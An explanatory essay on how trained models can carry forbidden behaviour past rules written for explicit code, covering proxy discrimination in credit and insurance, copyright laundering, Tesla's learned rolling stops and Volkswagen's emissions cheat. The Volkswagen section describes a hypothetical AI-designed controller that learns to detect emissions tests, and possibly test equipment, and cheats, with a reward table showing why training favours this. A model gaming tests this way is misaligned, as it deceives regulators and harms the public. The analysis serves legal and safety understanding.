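# Training as a way around rules written for explicit code: forbidden criteria, copyrighted works and patented methods in learned models

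## How a trained model differs from a written program, and what rules attach to

Many laws, licences and contracts restrict what a programmer may put into software. A lender may not write a line that lowers an applicant's score on account of race. A company needs permission to paste another firm's copyrighted text into its product or to code a method that someone else has patented. These rules suit explicit code, which consists of instructions that a person or a tool has written out, because a reader can point to the line that produces a behavior. Much software now relies instead on trained models, such as the neural networks behind chatbots and self-driving cars. A trained model's behavior comes from its weights, which are numbers that a computer has adjusted automatically to fit data or to earn rewards. The weights and the architecture, the fixed plan of how those numbers combine, together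 determine what the model computes.

A trained model can learn to weigh race, or to reproduce a page of a novel, without any line of code that specifies that behavior. Whether a rule written for explicit code still applies depends on whether it forbids the written instruction or the behavior. Lawmakers seldom had to specify which, because in explicit code the behavior came from a line someone had written.

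### One decision, made twice

Suppose the law forbids a bank to weigh ethnicity in lending, and a programmer does it anyway:

```
if missed_payments == 0 and ethnicity != "B":
    approve()
else:
    refuse()
```

An inspector who reads this program finds the offence in the first line. Deleting everything after "and" cures it.

Now suppose the bank has no such program. It has 200 old applications, all from people with no missed payments, and a loan officer's decision on each. Officers approved 40 of the 100 applications from the city's northern district and 80 of the 100 from the rest of the city. The rates differ because the officers disliked one ethnic group, most of whose members live in the northern district. The files list each applicant's district but not their ethnicity. The bank trains a model on these files to predict what an officer would decide.

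A very small model with two weights, $b$ and $w$, is enough for an example. It computes a score $s = b + wx$, where $x$ is 1 for an applicant from the north and 0 for anyone else, and turns the score into a probability of approval, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Both weights start at zero, so at first every applicant gets $p = 0.5$.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. The usual choice here is $-\log p$ when the officer approved and $-\log(1-p)$ when the officer refused, which is small when the model gave a high probability to the officer's actual decision. Gradient descent lowers the loss by finding which direction of change in each weight would raise it, then moving the weight a little the other way. For this model the slope of the loss is $p - y$ for $b$ and $(p - y)x$ for $w$, where $y$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. If the model gave a northern applicant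 ($x = 1$) a probability of 0.5 and the officer refused, the slope is 0.5 for both weights. With a step size of 0.1, both fall by 0.05, and the next northern applicant gets a probability of about 0.475.

After many passes through the files, the weights settle near $b = 1.39$ and $w = -1.79$. They give 0.8 to applicants from the rest of the city and 0.4 to applicants from the north, which are the officers' own approval rates. If the bank approves everyone above 0.5, it refuses every northern applicant, including the four in ten whom the officers would have approved. The model reproduces the officers' prejudice without containing any mention of ethnicity that someone could delete, and the cut-off makes the outcome stricter for northern applicants.

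With only two weights, a reader can spot the −1.79 and ask why it is there, but this becomes impossible as models grow. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who worked on Tesla's self-driving software, described this way of making software in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. People specify a goal and an architecture, and the computer searches the possible programs for one that works. Karpathy wrote that typical networks had millions of weights; large language models now have hundreds of billions or more. They are still trained as in the loan example, using backpropagation to find the slope for every weight at once efficiently.

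The goal can also be an outcome instead of a set of examples. Karpathy's other case is winning a game of Go. When nobody can supply the right answer for each situation, developers train the model on rewards. They let it act, score what happens, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely.

Developers also fix a trained network differently from a written program. When a network fails in some rare case, Karpathy wrote, they add more labelled examples of that case instead of writing a line of code to handle it. On this view, the dataset and the architecture are the real source code, and training compiles them into the finished network. The comparison helps locate the human choices, but it is less useful as a guide to inspection, because people can often work out what a program will do by reading its source code and mostly can't do the same for a network by reading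 a million training examples. Karpathy acknowledged that the networks work well but that it is very hard to tell how, and that they can fail by "silently adopting biases in their training data".

Most products built on a trained model also contain ordinary code, which collects the inputs and applies the cut-off. Trencseni (2025) summarizes a later Karpathy talk that adds a further layer, "Software 3.0", in which people program a large language model by writing prompts in English. An inspector can read a prompt, but the output still depends on the weights. British courts have held that a neural network is a computer program for the purposes of patent law, even though it lacks written instructions.

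### Three routes for a forbidden behavior

The bank's model learned the officers' prejudice by imitation. The examples contained the forbidden behavior and the loss measured distance from the examples, so the model became more prejudiced as it became more accurate. Barocas and Selbst (2015) warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an article on employment discrimination law, that data mining can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers in this way. Imitation can carry over other behavior too. A driving model trained on footage of people who roll through stop signs can learn to roll through them. Tesla had earlier written that maneuver into its software as an explicit function and then had to recall it. A language model trains by predicting the next word of existing texts, so it does best on any given passage if it can recite it.

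Reward can also teach a model forbidden behavior, even when the training data contain no example of it. A debt-collection system might be rewarded for the money it recovers. US law generally bars collectors from calling late at night. If late calls bring in more money, and the system can place them, training will favor them. This can happen even if the designers never thought about late calls, because the reward doesn't account for the rule.

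The last route is reconstruction of the forbidden criterion from correlated data. Suppose the bank discards the officers' decisions, including the prejudiced ones, and trains on whether past borrowers repaid. If repayment differs between ethnic groups, for whatever historical reason, a model that can work out ethnicity from district, surname and spending will sometimes predict repayment better, and gradient descent will keep whatever lowers the loss. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) uses the term "redundant encodings" for this problem, and says that accurate predictions will often rest on factors that correlate with legally forbidden ones, with no obvious way to say how strong a correlation should cause worry. The legal side of the same problem is proxy discrimination, the use of a neutral-looking variable whose predictive value comes at least partly from its link to a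 protected trait.

A summary of one chapter, *When is Automated Decision Making Legitimate?* (2025), from a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, also distinguishes software that replicates informal human judgment, such as an essay grader, from software that learns new decision rules from data, such as a system that picks areas for police patrols from historical crime records. The second kind isn't necessarily safer, even though it has no human judgment to copy, because its data can reflect earlier human decisions. Crime records, for example, depend partly on where police went before.

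Real cases often combine these routes. In the loan example, the model learned the prejudice by imitation and applied it using the applicant's district. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because they need different fixes. Better examples address imitation and a better score addresses reward, but a model can rebuild a forbidden trait even when the examples are clean and the score is sensible.

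### What a rule can attach to

The offending line in the bank's written program was a piece of text, good evidence of what its author meant, a step the computer performed, a cause of refusals, and a product of the way the bank made software. A rule aimed at any one of these features would have covered the line. Training separates these features, so they no longer all belong to one line.

Nothing in a trained model's weights reads as an instruction about ethnicity, so a ban on writing such an instruction has nothing to apply to. The list of inputs is still readable, and some rules apply to that. Peter Chase of the German Marshall Fund described one to US senators in May 2019, in a hearing printed as the Senate Banking Committee's *Privacy Rights and Data Collection in a Digital Economy* (2021). Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, prohibits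 processing data on racial origin, health, political beliefs and other sensitive matters unless one of ten exceptions applies. Read literally, a ban on an input is easy for a model to satisfy, as in the example, where the bank never recorded ethnicity. Copyright is harder, since a protected text may persist in the weights in a form that no one can read but the model can turn back into words. Courts have disagreed over whether that is a copy.

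Other rules depend on what a person intended or agreed to. Someone who trains a model can still have a forbidden intention, but there is no longer a line of code that would prove it. Training can also produce the same behavior when nobody intended it. Antitrust law, for instance, punishes competitors who agree on prices. If two sellers' pricing models separately learn that undercutting each other is unprofitable, customers may pay higher prices even though there is no agreement for a court to find.

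A method patent covers a series of steps, and it is uncertain how training affects whether a program performs them. A trained model certainly performs steps, but Karpathy noted that a typical network consists mostly of two operations, multiplying matrices and setting negative numbers to zero. A court has to choose whether to describe a model by these operations or by what they accomplish. If it chooses the operations, nearly all networks do the same thing and none performs a patented method for, say, compressing video, but a network might perform that method if the court considers what the multiplications accomplish.

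Anyone with the records can count the bank's refusals in each district, whether a written program or a trained model produced them. US discrimination law has separate categories for the criteria used in a decision and for its results. *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), an article on credit pricing, explains that disparate treatment covers cases in which the decision-maker directly considers a forbidden characteristic, while disparate impact covers neutral conduct with a discriminatory effect. The effect alone does not settle liability, which also depends on whether the practice has a sufficient justification. Barocas and Selbst trace the tension between the two categories to two theories of what discrimination law is for. Anticlassification holds that the wrong lies in sorting people by the trait, while antisubordination is concerned with whether a practice keeps a group in a lower position.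 A model without the ethnicity column can satisfy the first theory, at least on its surface, and still badly violate the second.

Rules can also apply to how the system is made, and training gives regulators more to examine, including where the examples came from, who labelled them, what the loss or reward measured, and which tests the developer ran. The GDPR also imposes duties of this kind. Chase told the Senate Banking Committee that companies must keep records, and must assess the impact on data protection before they process large amounts of sensitive data. Jay Cline of the accounting firm PwC said that the regulation had turned two good industry habits, the data inventory and the privacy impact assessment, into legal requirements.

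An implementation rule concerns what a system contains or how it computes, such as a ban on a given input or line of code. A behavior rule concerns what a system does or causes, however it was built. A process rule concerns how people make the system, such as duties on training data, testing and records. One statute can contain more than one kind of rule, as the GDPR does. Rules about intent or agreement fit none of these three categories because they concern people rather than systems. They are among the rules that training disrupts most.

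### Evasion, accident and the word "laundering"

Someone who understands this could exploit it deliberately. Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking service Pinboard, gave the same Senate hearing a hypothetical example. A lender wants to lend only to women in their thirties who have no child and will not have one. The law prevents the lender from doing so directly. But if the lender can train a model on enough data to identify those women without looking at any protected category, Ceglowski said, "I have effectively evaded the regulation". He named no lender that had done this. Barocas and Selbst call the deliberate version masking, but in a statement to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission they stressed that data-driven decisions can also discriminate unintentionally.

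A lender that set out to find childless women and a lender that only wanted to predict who was most likely to repay might end up with much the same weights, so it can be impossible to tell them apart from the model alone. Evidence of purpose has to come from other sources, such as emails, the data the lender chose to buy, and the quantity it trained the model to predict.

The word "laundering" blurs this distinction, and its meaning has shifted as it spread. In *The Moral Economy of Tech*, a June 2016 talk to social scientists in Berkeley, Ceglowski said that "machine learning is like money laundering for bias." The complaint was about responsibility, because programmers who could be accused of rigging an algorithm had found a mathematical apparatus to blame instead, one that made the status quo look inevitable. Ceglowski first tied the phrase to a particular set of rules, the limits on discrimination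 in lending, in the 2019 testimony.

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham tried to define agency laundering precisely. On their definition, a bank launders its agency if it is morally responsible for lending decisions, gives a model some part in causing them, credits the model with qualities such as neutrality or reliability, thereby obscures its own part, and so fails to account properly for what happens. They argue that the Houston school district did this when it dismissed teachers based on an opaque scoring system. In their view, the Wisconsin courts did not do so when they used a risk score in sentencing Eric Loomis, because the state's supreme court required judges to support any such score with independent reasons. Because the definition requires concealment, a bank that openly explained its model and took the blame for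 it would not be laundering its agency, even if the model completely defeated the lending rules. Rubel and colleagues left open how far laundering must be intentional, though they thought their definition compatible with doing it by accident.

Programmers also applied the word "laundering" to copyright. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot was trained on data that included code under the GPL, a licence that obliges people who distribute adapted code to share it on the same terms. In June 2021 a developer who posts as eevee asked how this was not "laundering open source code into commercial works". The legal blog TechnoLlama quoted the post and doubted that there was infringement, since Copilot seemed unlikely to reproduce large chunks from any one source and short matches might just be common ways of doing something. DeVault (2022), in *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering*, answered with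 an example of Copilot reproducing a GPL-licensed function verbatim under the wrong licence. DeVault ran a company that competed with GitHub, and admitted that a suggestive prompt had provoked the output. But DeVault's post distinguishes a customer who unknowingly receives licensed code from one who trains a model to regurgitate a function in order to escape its licence, while the slogan covers both.

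Andy Baio's "AI data laundering", from the autumn of 2022, describes a different practice. In a passage quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2022), Baio argued that companies hand data collection and model training to non-commercial bodies and so "avoid accountability and potential legal liability". The data is laundered by passing through a university or a nonprofit, whose copying is easier to defend. The same arrangement could work for a database with no model in it.

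For questions about rules, a narrower sense is more useful than any of these. Laundering here means that a behavior forbidden in explicit code reappears in a trained model, outside the wording or reach of the rule. The term doesn't imply intent, which needs separate evidence in each case. It also doesn't imply that the behavior is now permitted, since a rule about results may still apply in full.

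Training probably doesn't always hide things, though the image suggests that it does. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in 2019 that algorithms can make discrimination easier to identify. According to the summary of their argument on Joi Ito's Web, discrimination is hard to prove today mainly because human decisions are opaque. People can invent justifications afterwards or act on biases they do not know they have. For example, nobody could have given the bank's loan officers the same application twice, with only the district changed, and trusted the second answer. An investigator can run this test on the model if the bank gives access to it.

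## Law-breaking learned from examples and rewards: stop signs and emissions tests

Tesla has twice built cars that roll through stop signs, first by writing the maneuver into their software and later by training a network on human driving. The offence and the federal regulator were also the same both times, so the two versions can be compared unusually directly.

### The rolling stop that Tesla wrote

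Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In October 2020, an update to the test version added a "rolling stop" function, which let the car go through a stop sign without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions that all had to hold. The driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop, an intersection where every road has a stop sign, at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The software had to have detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection, and no pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be good enough, and every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

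Rolling through a stop sign is illegal in most states, according to Green Car Reports. Tesla discussed the function with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on January 10 and 19, 2022. On January 20 it decided to recall all 53,822 cars that had the software. Tesla switched the function off with an over-the-air update, so owners didn't have to bring their cars in. The company knew of no crash or injury connected with the function, but described it as a safety defect in its letter to owners, headed *Important Safety Recall*.

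On the recall form, Tesla gave the function's specification as the cause of the defect, because the cars were doing what its engineers had designed them to do.

### The rolling stop that Tesla trained

In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto in a car running version 12 of FSD. According to Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, Musk and Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software team, said during the drive that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for controlling the car and version 12 had "basically none of that". Version 12 used a network trained on video from Tesla's customers. Musk said it had no line of code for stopping at a stop sign.

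At one intersection the car slowed for the stop sign but drove over the painted stop line without stopping. Elluswamy said that, in data Tesla had analyzed, only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey them because regulators insisted.

The 0.5% figure depends heavily on which intersections Tesla looked at and what it counted as a stop. A driver who creeps forward at half a mile an hour has technically not stopped. But even if the figure is only roughly right, a model trained to imitate human drivers would learn not to stop fully at stop signs.

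Suppose the training data contain 1,000 clips of drivers at empty all-way stops. The driver stops fully in five clips and slows to 4 mph in the other 995. If the network predicts the lowest speed a driver would reach, and training penalizes the square of its error, its best answer is the average, $0.995 \times 4 = 3.98$ mph. If it instead predicts probabilities for "stop" and "roll", using the same loss as the bank's model, it will give stopping a probability of 0.5%. A car that always takes the likelier action will then roll every time, turning a tendency in the data into a fixed practice, as the bank's cut-off did.

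By the same arithmetic, imitation removes rare offences. If five drivers in 1,000 ignored the sign at full speed and everyone else stopped, a car that took the more likely action would always stop. Imitation therefore tends to preserve only the offences that most drivers commit.

One remedy is to reweight the data, so that each full stop counts as if it appeared $k$ times. If $p$ is the original share of full stops, the network now sees a share of

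$$q = \frac{kp}{kp + (1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.005$, each full stop needs a weight of 199 to make stopping and rolling equally common, and 19,701 to bring stopping to 99%. The result also depends on what the network predicts. With a weight of 199, the network that predicts a speed would slow to 2 mph, which none of the drivers did and which is still illegal.

A real network's output also depends on the scene, so it matters why those five drivers stopped. If all five were waiting for someone just outside the camera's view, the network may learn to stop when there are hints of another person and to keep rolling when there are none. Giving those five examples extra weight won't fix that, so Tesla would need new ones, perhaps from drivers it told to stop at every sign. Those drivers might have other habits, such as being slow to set off, that the network would copy too. Musk said only that Tesla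 had trained the behavior in, and that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving.

Regulators made the same demand of Tesla in both cases, so training did not exempt it from the rule, but it did change the work needed to comply. Tesla could delete the coded function and know that it was gone, whereas it had to train version 12 to make full stops and then check the results on the road. The learned behavior also lacked the seven written conditions. Nothing in Musk's account guarantees that a learned roll stays below 5.6 mph or happens only on slow streets with nobody around, since its limits depend on what the system learned from the footage.

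### Should the cars have to stop?

If nearly every driver rolls through stop signs, and most of them do it safely, a car that always stops meets a stricter standard than good human drivers do. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argued against the recall in *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* (2022) and in the discussion below it. He argued that rolling through a deserted intersection is safe and that a car at the rolling-stop function's top speed can stop in 1.1 feet. Many countries rarely use stop signs, preferring yield signs and roundabouts, and have better safety records than the United States. Templeton also thought NHTSA was claiming a new power. It had never blocked the sale of a car for being able to do 100 mph, and any ordinary car will drive through a stop sign if the driver doesn't brake.

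The 1.1-foot figure is right only for the braking itself. It implies a deceleration of about 0.95 g, close to the limit on dry pavement, and no delay before the brakes act. If the software takes half a second to detect a child, the car covers another four feet before braking. That is still a short distance, and Templeton is probably right that the coded function added little risk. Tesla's record of no known crashes in 15 months also suggests low risk, though it is weak evidence without a count of how often the cars rolled through stop signs.

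The comparison with other countries is less convincing. At a yield sign, everyone can expect that a car might not stop, whereas a pedestrian at an American stop sign may step out because the law requires the car to stop. If rolling through an intersection is safe enough, the city can put up a yield sign instead.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in self-driving car safety, objected to who was making the decision. A commenter on Templeton's post quoted him as saying that drivers who turned the function on had no idea what they were agreeing to, because Tesla disclosed exactly how it behaved only in the recall. They would still have been liable if the car hit someone. Templeton agreed that many users hadn't known the car could roll, but replied that the prototype did vastly more dangerous things and that the rolling stop "was just the only one that was deliberate."

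That reply points to an awkward incentive. A regulator could easily identify a deliberate function with written limits, and Tesla could easily remove it, so a company that wants to avoid recalls might prefer its cars to learn rolling stops from data. But Templeton's defence of the rolling stop depends on those written limits, especially the low speed and the empty intersection, so it supports the coded version much better than a learned one.

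### What US investigators have established

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened a much larger inquiry into trained driving software, examining traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. The opening summary, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes, and 23 injuries. Most of the reports describe cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes.

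NHTSA has not attributed these incidents to bad habits learned from human drivers, and some details fit that explanation poorly. Few human drivers turn into oncoming traffic. Some of the cars stopped fully at a red light and then drove on while it was still red. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem. A fault that recurs at one intersection may come from something local, such as a signal that the cameras misread.

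On December 3, 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for the causes of the alleged violations. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from the company and 4 media reports. Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026) counts these as 80 "documented violations", but the agency's letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), treats them as allegations. For each alleged crash, NHTSA wants a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and shows what signals the system perceived, whether it perceived them correctly and what it planned to do. Those records could show whether a car mistook a red light for a green one or recognized the red light and planned to go anyway. Only the second case would suggest that the network had learned to disobey, and investigators would still need to examine the training data to find out how. The letter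 makes eleven requests, none of them specifically for those data.

Tesla was slow to answer. In January 2026 it said it had 8,313 records left to review by hand and could review about 300 a day (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). NHTSA granted several extensions, and its March 20 memo moved the deadline for the final answers to April 17. The inquiry is a preliminary evaluation, which NHTSA must upgrade to an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026). A separate inquiry into how FSD handles poor visibility reached that stage in March 2026, but the one on traffic violations does not appear to have done so by early December.

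Even if NHTSA confirms the violations, they won't automatically count as a defect. Tesla describes FSD as a system that needs a fully attentive driver, and the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law. NHTSA is therefore focusing on whether the car acts so unexpectedly that the driver has no chance to intervene.

Tesla can't rely on that argument for its robotaxis when nobody is at the wheel. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency's summary, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), estimates the fleet at 1,000 cars and lists four incidents, none of them a crash. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA has until about January 21, 2027 to grant or deny the petition, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026).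 Granting it would open a formal investigation.

Imitation is a plausible cause, because many people speed past schools. But a car could also misread the sign or fail to recognize that the lower limit applies at that hour. *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (Claims Journal, 2026), which reports the petition, links to an earlier story about a Belgian safety group that found Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits.

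The same caution applies to a July 2025 crash in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, where a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign and killed Stephen Field, the 82-year-old driver of another car. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a report in which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was on, but that doesn't explain why the car failed to stop. The best evidence of a learned offence is still the 2023 demonstration, in which the car did what Tesla's engineer said most drivers do, though the evidence is a blurry video of a single intersection.

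### Volkswagen's cheat, and one that nobody wrote

Training on rewards, unlike imitation, needs no offenders to copy. The standard illustration starts from a cheat that people wrote by hand.

Volkswagen sold about half a million diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2015, with software that detected emissions tests. Laboratories test a car on rollers, following a fixed schedule of speeds, so the wheels turn while the steering wheel barely moves. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in its September 2015 notice of violation that the software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The low-emission setting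 used more fuel (Doctorow, 2017, *Demon-Haunted World*), so Volkswagen had a reason to confine it to the laboratory.

In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier describes how engine software could cheat on an emissions test without anyone intending it. Engineers ask an AI to design software that maximizes performance and still passes the test. Human engineers could hardly build Volkswagen's solution without knowing that they were cheating, but an AI has no concept of cheating unless somebody puts it into the goal. It might therefore find the same solution, and the engineers might never notice because the AI's workings are hard to interpret. Schneier's shorter version, *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), makes the general point that "any goal we specify will necessarily be incomplete."

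A small example shows why training would favor the cheat. Suppose a model loses one point in fuel and performance for each mile it cleans the exhaust. For each mile it doesn't, it loses ten points during a test and nothing on the road. Half the training miles are test miles.

| What the software does | Score per test mile | Score per road mile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cleans the exhaust | −1 | −1 | −1 |
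| Never cleans it | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| Cleans it only during tests | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Cleaning the exhaust only during tests scores best. Training can find this solution if the software receives the steering angle or anything else that differs between a laboratory and a road. The engineers wouldn't have written anything about recognizing tests. Their mistake was to leave road emissions out of the score. If they deducted ten points for uncleaned exhaust everywhere, cheating would average −5.5 and always cleaning would score best.

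No carmaker is known to have done this by accident, so no court has had to decide whether it is illegal. US regulations (40 CFR 86.1803-01) define a defeat device broadly, as any auxiliary emission control device that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. There are exceptions, such as when the official test substantially includes those conditions or when the device is needed to protect the vehicle from damage or accident.

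The regulation defines an auxiliary emission control device as any "element of design" that senses speed, temperature or any other parameter for the purpose of activating, adjusting, delaying or switching off part of the emission controls. An element of design can be software, a calibration (the numbers that engineers tune in a control system) or even "the results of systems interaction", so a trained network's weights fit easily, even if the network contains no hardware or distinct routine of the kind the word "device" suggests.

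The phrase "for the purpose of" is harder to apply. A manufacturer could say that nobody intended the network to sense a test. A regulator could answer that the purpose belongs to the design, and that this network uses the steering angle to turn down the exhaust treatment. The regulator's reading seems better, because the sentence describes what an element of design does and doesn't mention a designer's state of mind. The exceptions would not help the manufacturer much either. To claim that the engine needed protection, the manufacturer would have to explain why the network cuts the treatment, and it doesn't know why.

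Carmakers must also describe their auxiliary emission control devices when they apply for the certificate that lets them sell a car model, and a company can't describe a device it doesn't know about. In 2015 the EPA argued that Volkswagen's certificates did not cover its cars, because the cars differed from their descriptions in the applications. That argument would work just as well against a company whose software cheated without the company intending it.

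The Clean Air Act also bans parts whose principal effect is to defeat emission controls, if the seller knows or should know that the part is for that use. "Should know" is a demanding standard for carmakers now that the Volkswagen case has made this cheat well known in the industry. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheat by measuring exhaust on the road, without reading the code. A company could test a trained controller the same way, but the test could fail if the controller had also learned to detect the measuring equipment.

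The lack of a human author would matter most in criminal law. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to charges that included conspiracy, and prosecutors could point to employees who had designed the software and hidden it from regulators. In Schneier's version, nobody has agreed to cheat, so prosecutors would have no basis for a conspiracy charge until someone at the company discovered what the software was doing and kept selling the cars.

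## How a model rebuilds a forbidden criterion from permitted data

A deleted trait, such as a borrower's ethnicity, keeps its influence through correlated data such as district or surname. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and a simple formula gives its size.

### A postcode with no effect of its own

Suppose a bank's borrowers belong to two equally large groups, A and B. In group A 10% of borrowers default, and in group B 5% do. The bank's data include a flag for certain postcodes, where 80% of group A and 20% of group B live. Within each group, borrowers default at the same rate whether or not they live in those postcodes.

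The bank deletes group membership and trains a model to predict default from the flag. Because the groups are the same size, 80% of the borrowers in the flagged postcodes belong to A, so the default rate there is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 9\%$. Everywhere else it is $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 5 = 6\%$. The model predicts 9% and 6%, the most accurate predictions possible from the flag alone. Its prediction is therefore three percentage points higher for borrowers in flagged postcodes, even though their address has no effect on repayment.

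To see where the three points come from, write the outcome as

$$y = a + \beta x + \gamma d + e,$$

where $x$ is the proxy (1 in a flagged postcode, otherwise 0) and $d$ is the trait (1 for group A, otherwise 0). The proxy's own effect is $\beta$, the trait's effect is $\gamma$, and $e$ is everything else, which has no correlation with either. If the bank fits a straight line using $x$ alone, the weight on $x$ is the covariance of $x$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $x$. Substituting the equation for $y$ gives

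$$b = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,\; a + \beta x + \gamma d + e)}{\mathrm{var}(x)} = \beta + \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,d)}{\mathrm{var}(x)} = \beta + \gamma\delta.$$

Once the trait $d$ is deleted from the inputs, the weight on the proxy is the proxy's own effect $\beta$ plus the trait's effect $\gamma$ times $\delta$, the proxy's association with the trait. For a yes-or-no flag, $\delta$ is the share of group A inside the flagged postcodes minus the share outside, which here is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. With $\beta$ at 0 and $\gamma$ at 5 points, the weight is $5 \times 0.6 = 3$ points. Deleting $d$ leaves $\gamma$ and $\delta$ unchanged and only moves part of the trait's effect onto the postcode.

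The model also misjudges individuals in both groups. A member of B in a flagged postcode has a 5% risk and gets a prediction of 9%, while a member of A who lives elsewhere has a 10% risk and gets 6%. If flooding in the flagged postcodes added, say, one point of real risk, the weight would be 4, and an inspector could not tell from that number that only a quarter of it came from flooding.

A neural network has no single weight to take apart in this way, but the same thing happens. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, wrote the best prediction from permitted data $x$ as

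$$\mu(x) = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d \mid x),$$

where $\mu(x,d)$ is the expected outcome for someone with data $x$ and trait $d$, and $P(d \mid x)$ is the probability of having that trait given the data. A model that predicts well from $x$ is therefore implicitly guessing the trait, even if it has never seen the trait and nobody asked it to guess. Lindholm and colleagues showed this on 100,000 simulated health-insurance policies in which four in five smokers were women. They trained neural networks without telling them anyone's sex, and the networks predicted higher childbirth costs for smokers.

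### When a proxy counts as discrimination

Almost every variable a lender or insurer might use correlates with some protected trait, so correlation alone can't be the test for proxy discrimination. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) limits the term to practices that fall disproportionately on a protected group and are useful to the firm at least partly for that reason.

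Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Its members are relatively likely to have these variants in the family, which is presumably why membership predicts claims. The insurer is therefore discriminating by proxy on genetic information. It is probably not discriminating by proxy on race, even if the charge falls mostly on Black customers, because membership would predict claims just as well among applicants of the same race. An investigator can check either claim by adding the suspected trait to the model and seeing whether the neutral variable keeps its weight. In the postcode example, the weight drops from three points to zero.

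American car and home insurers use credit information to set premiums, and critics say the information is a proxy for race and income. Prince and Schwarcz accept that the practice burdens poor and minority customers, but they think most of the evidence suggests that credit scores predict claims because they reflect how careful people are. If so, the practice has a disparate impact without being proxy discrimination.

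Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveyed earlier definitions and found that they variously depend on statistical association, causal effect or intention. A bank that only asked for accurate predictions of default has not committed proxy discrimination under a definition based on intention. Prince and Schwarcz's definition covers the bank's conduct, and is more useful here because it describes what the model does with the data.

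The best-known historical case of proxy discrimination was intentional. Banks and insurers refused to serve mostly Black neighborhoods, a practice called redlining, after the law stopped them from openly refusing customers because of race. Prince and Schwarcz cite research finding that insurers' redlining did not accurately reflect the risks in those areas. A model trained on accurate claims records would have been unlikely to reproduce it. Prince and Schwarcz worry more about traits that do predict the outcome, where a firm can discriminate by proxy without knowing it.

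"Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data" sorts these cases by why the forbidden trait predicts the outcome. In causal proxy discrimination, the trait itself causes the outcome. People with enough repeats in the gene for Huntington's disease essentially always develop the disease, and other data predict it only by revealing who has the gene. If the law bars a model from using the genetic test, visits to a Huntington's support group's website become valuable data. In opaque proxy discrimination, the trait stands in for a cause that nobody can measure well. Young women tend to drive more safely than young men, but insurers have little direct data on how carefully people drive, so a model that isn't given sex will predict better if it can infer it. In indirect proxy discrimination, the firm could have measured the real cause but didn't. An employer that needs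 tall workers but has no data on height ends up with a model that picks out men by what they watch on Netflix.

In real cases, a forbidden criterion usually predicts an outcome for several reasons. Women live longer than men partly for biological reasons such as hormones, partly because they smoke and drink less, and partly for social reasons that are hard to measure. A life insurer's model that worked out sex from people's names would capture the effects of all three.

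### Why better prediction can make it worse

More data would fix the employer's problem, because inferring people's sex doesn't improve a model's predictions once it has everyone's height. It may eventually fix the car insurer's problem too, as devices in cars record sudden stops and other signs of careless driving. But more data makes the Huntington's case worse, because no permitted variable can replace the gene, so each new piece of data only helps the model infer who carries it.

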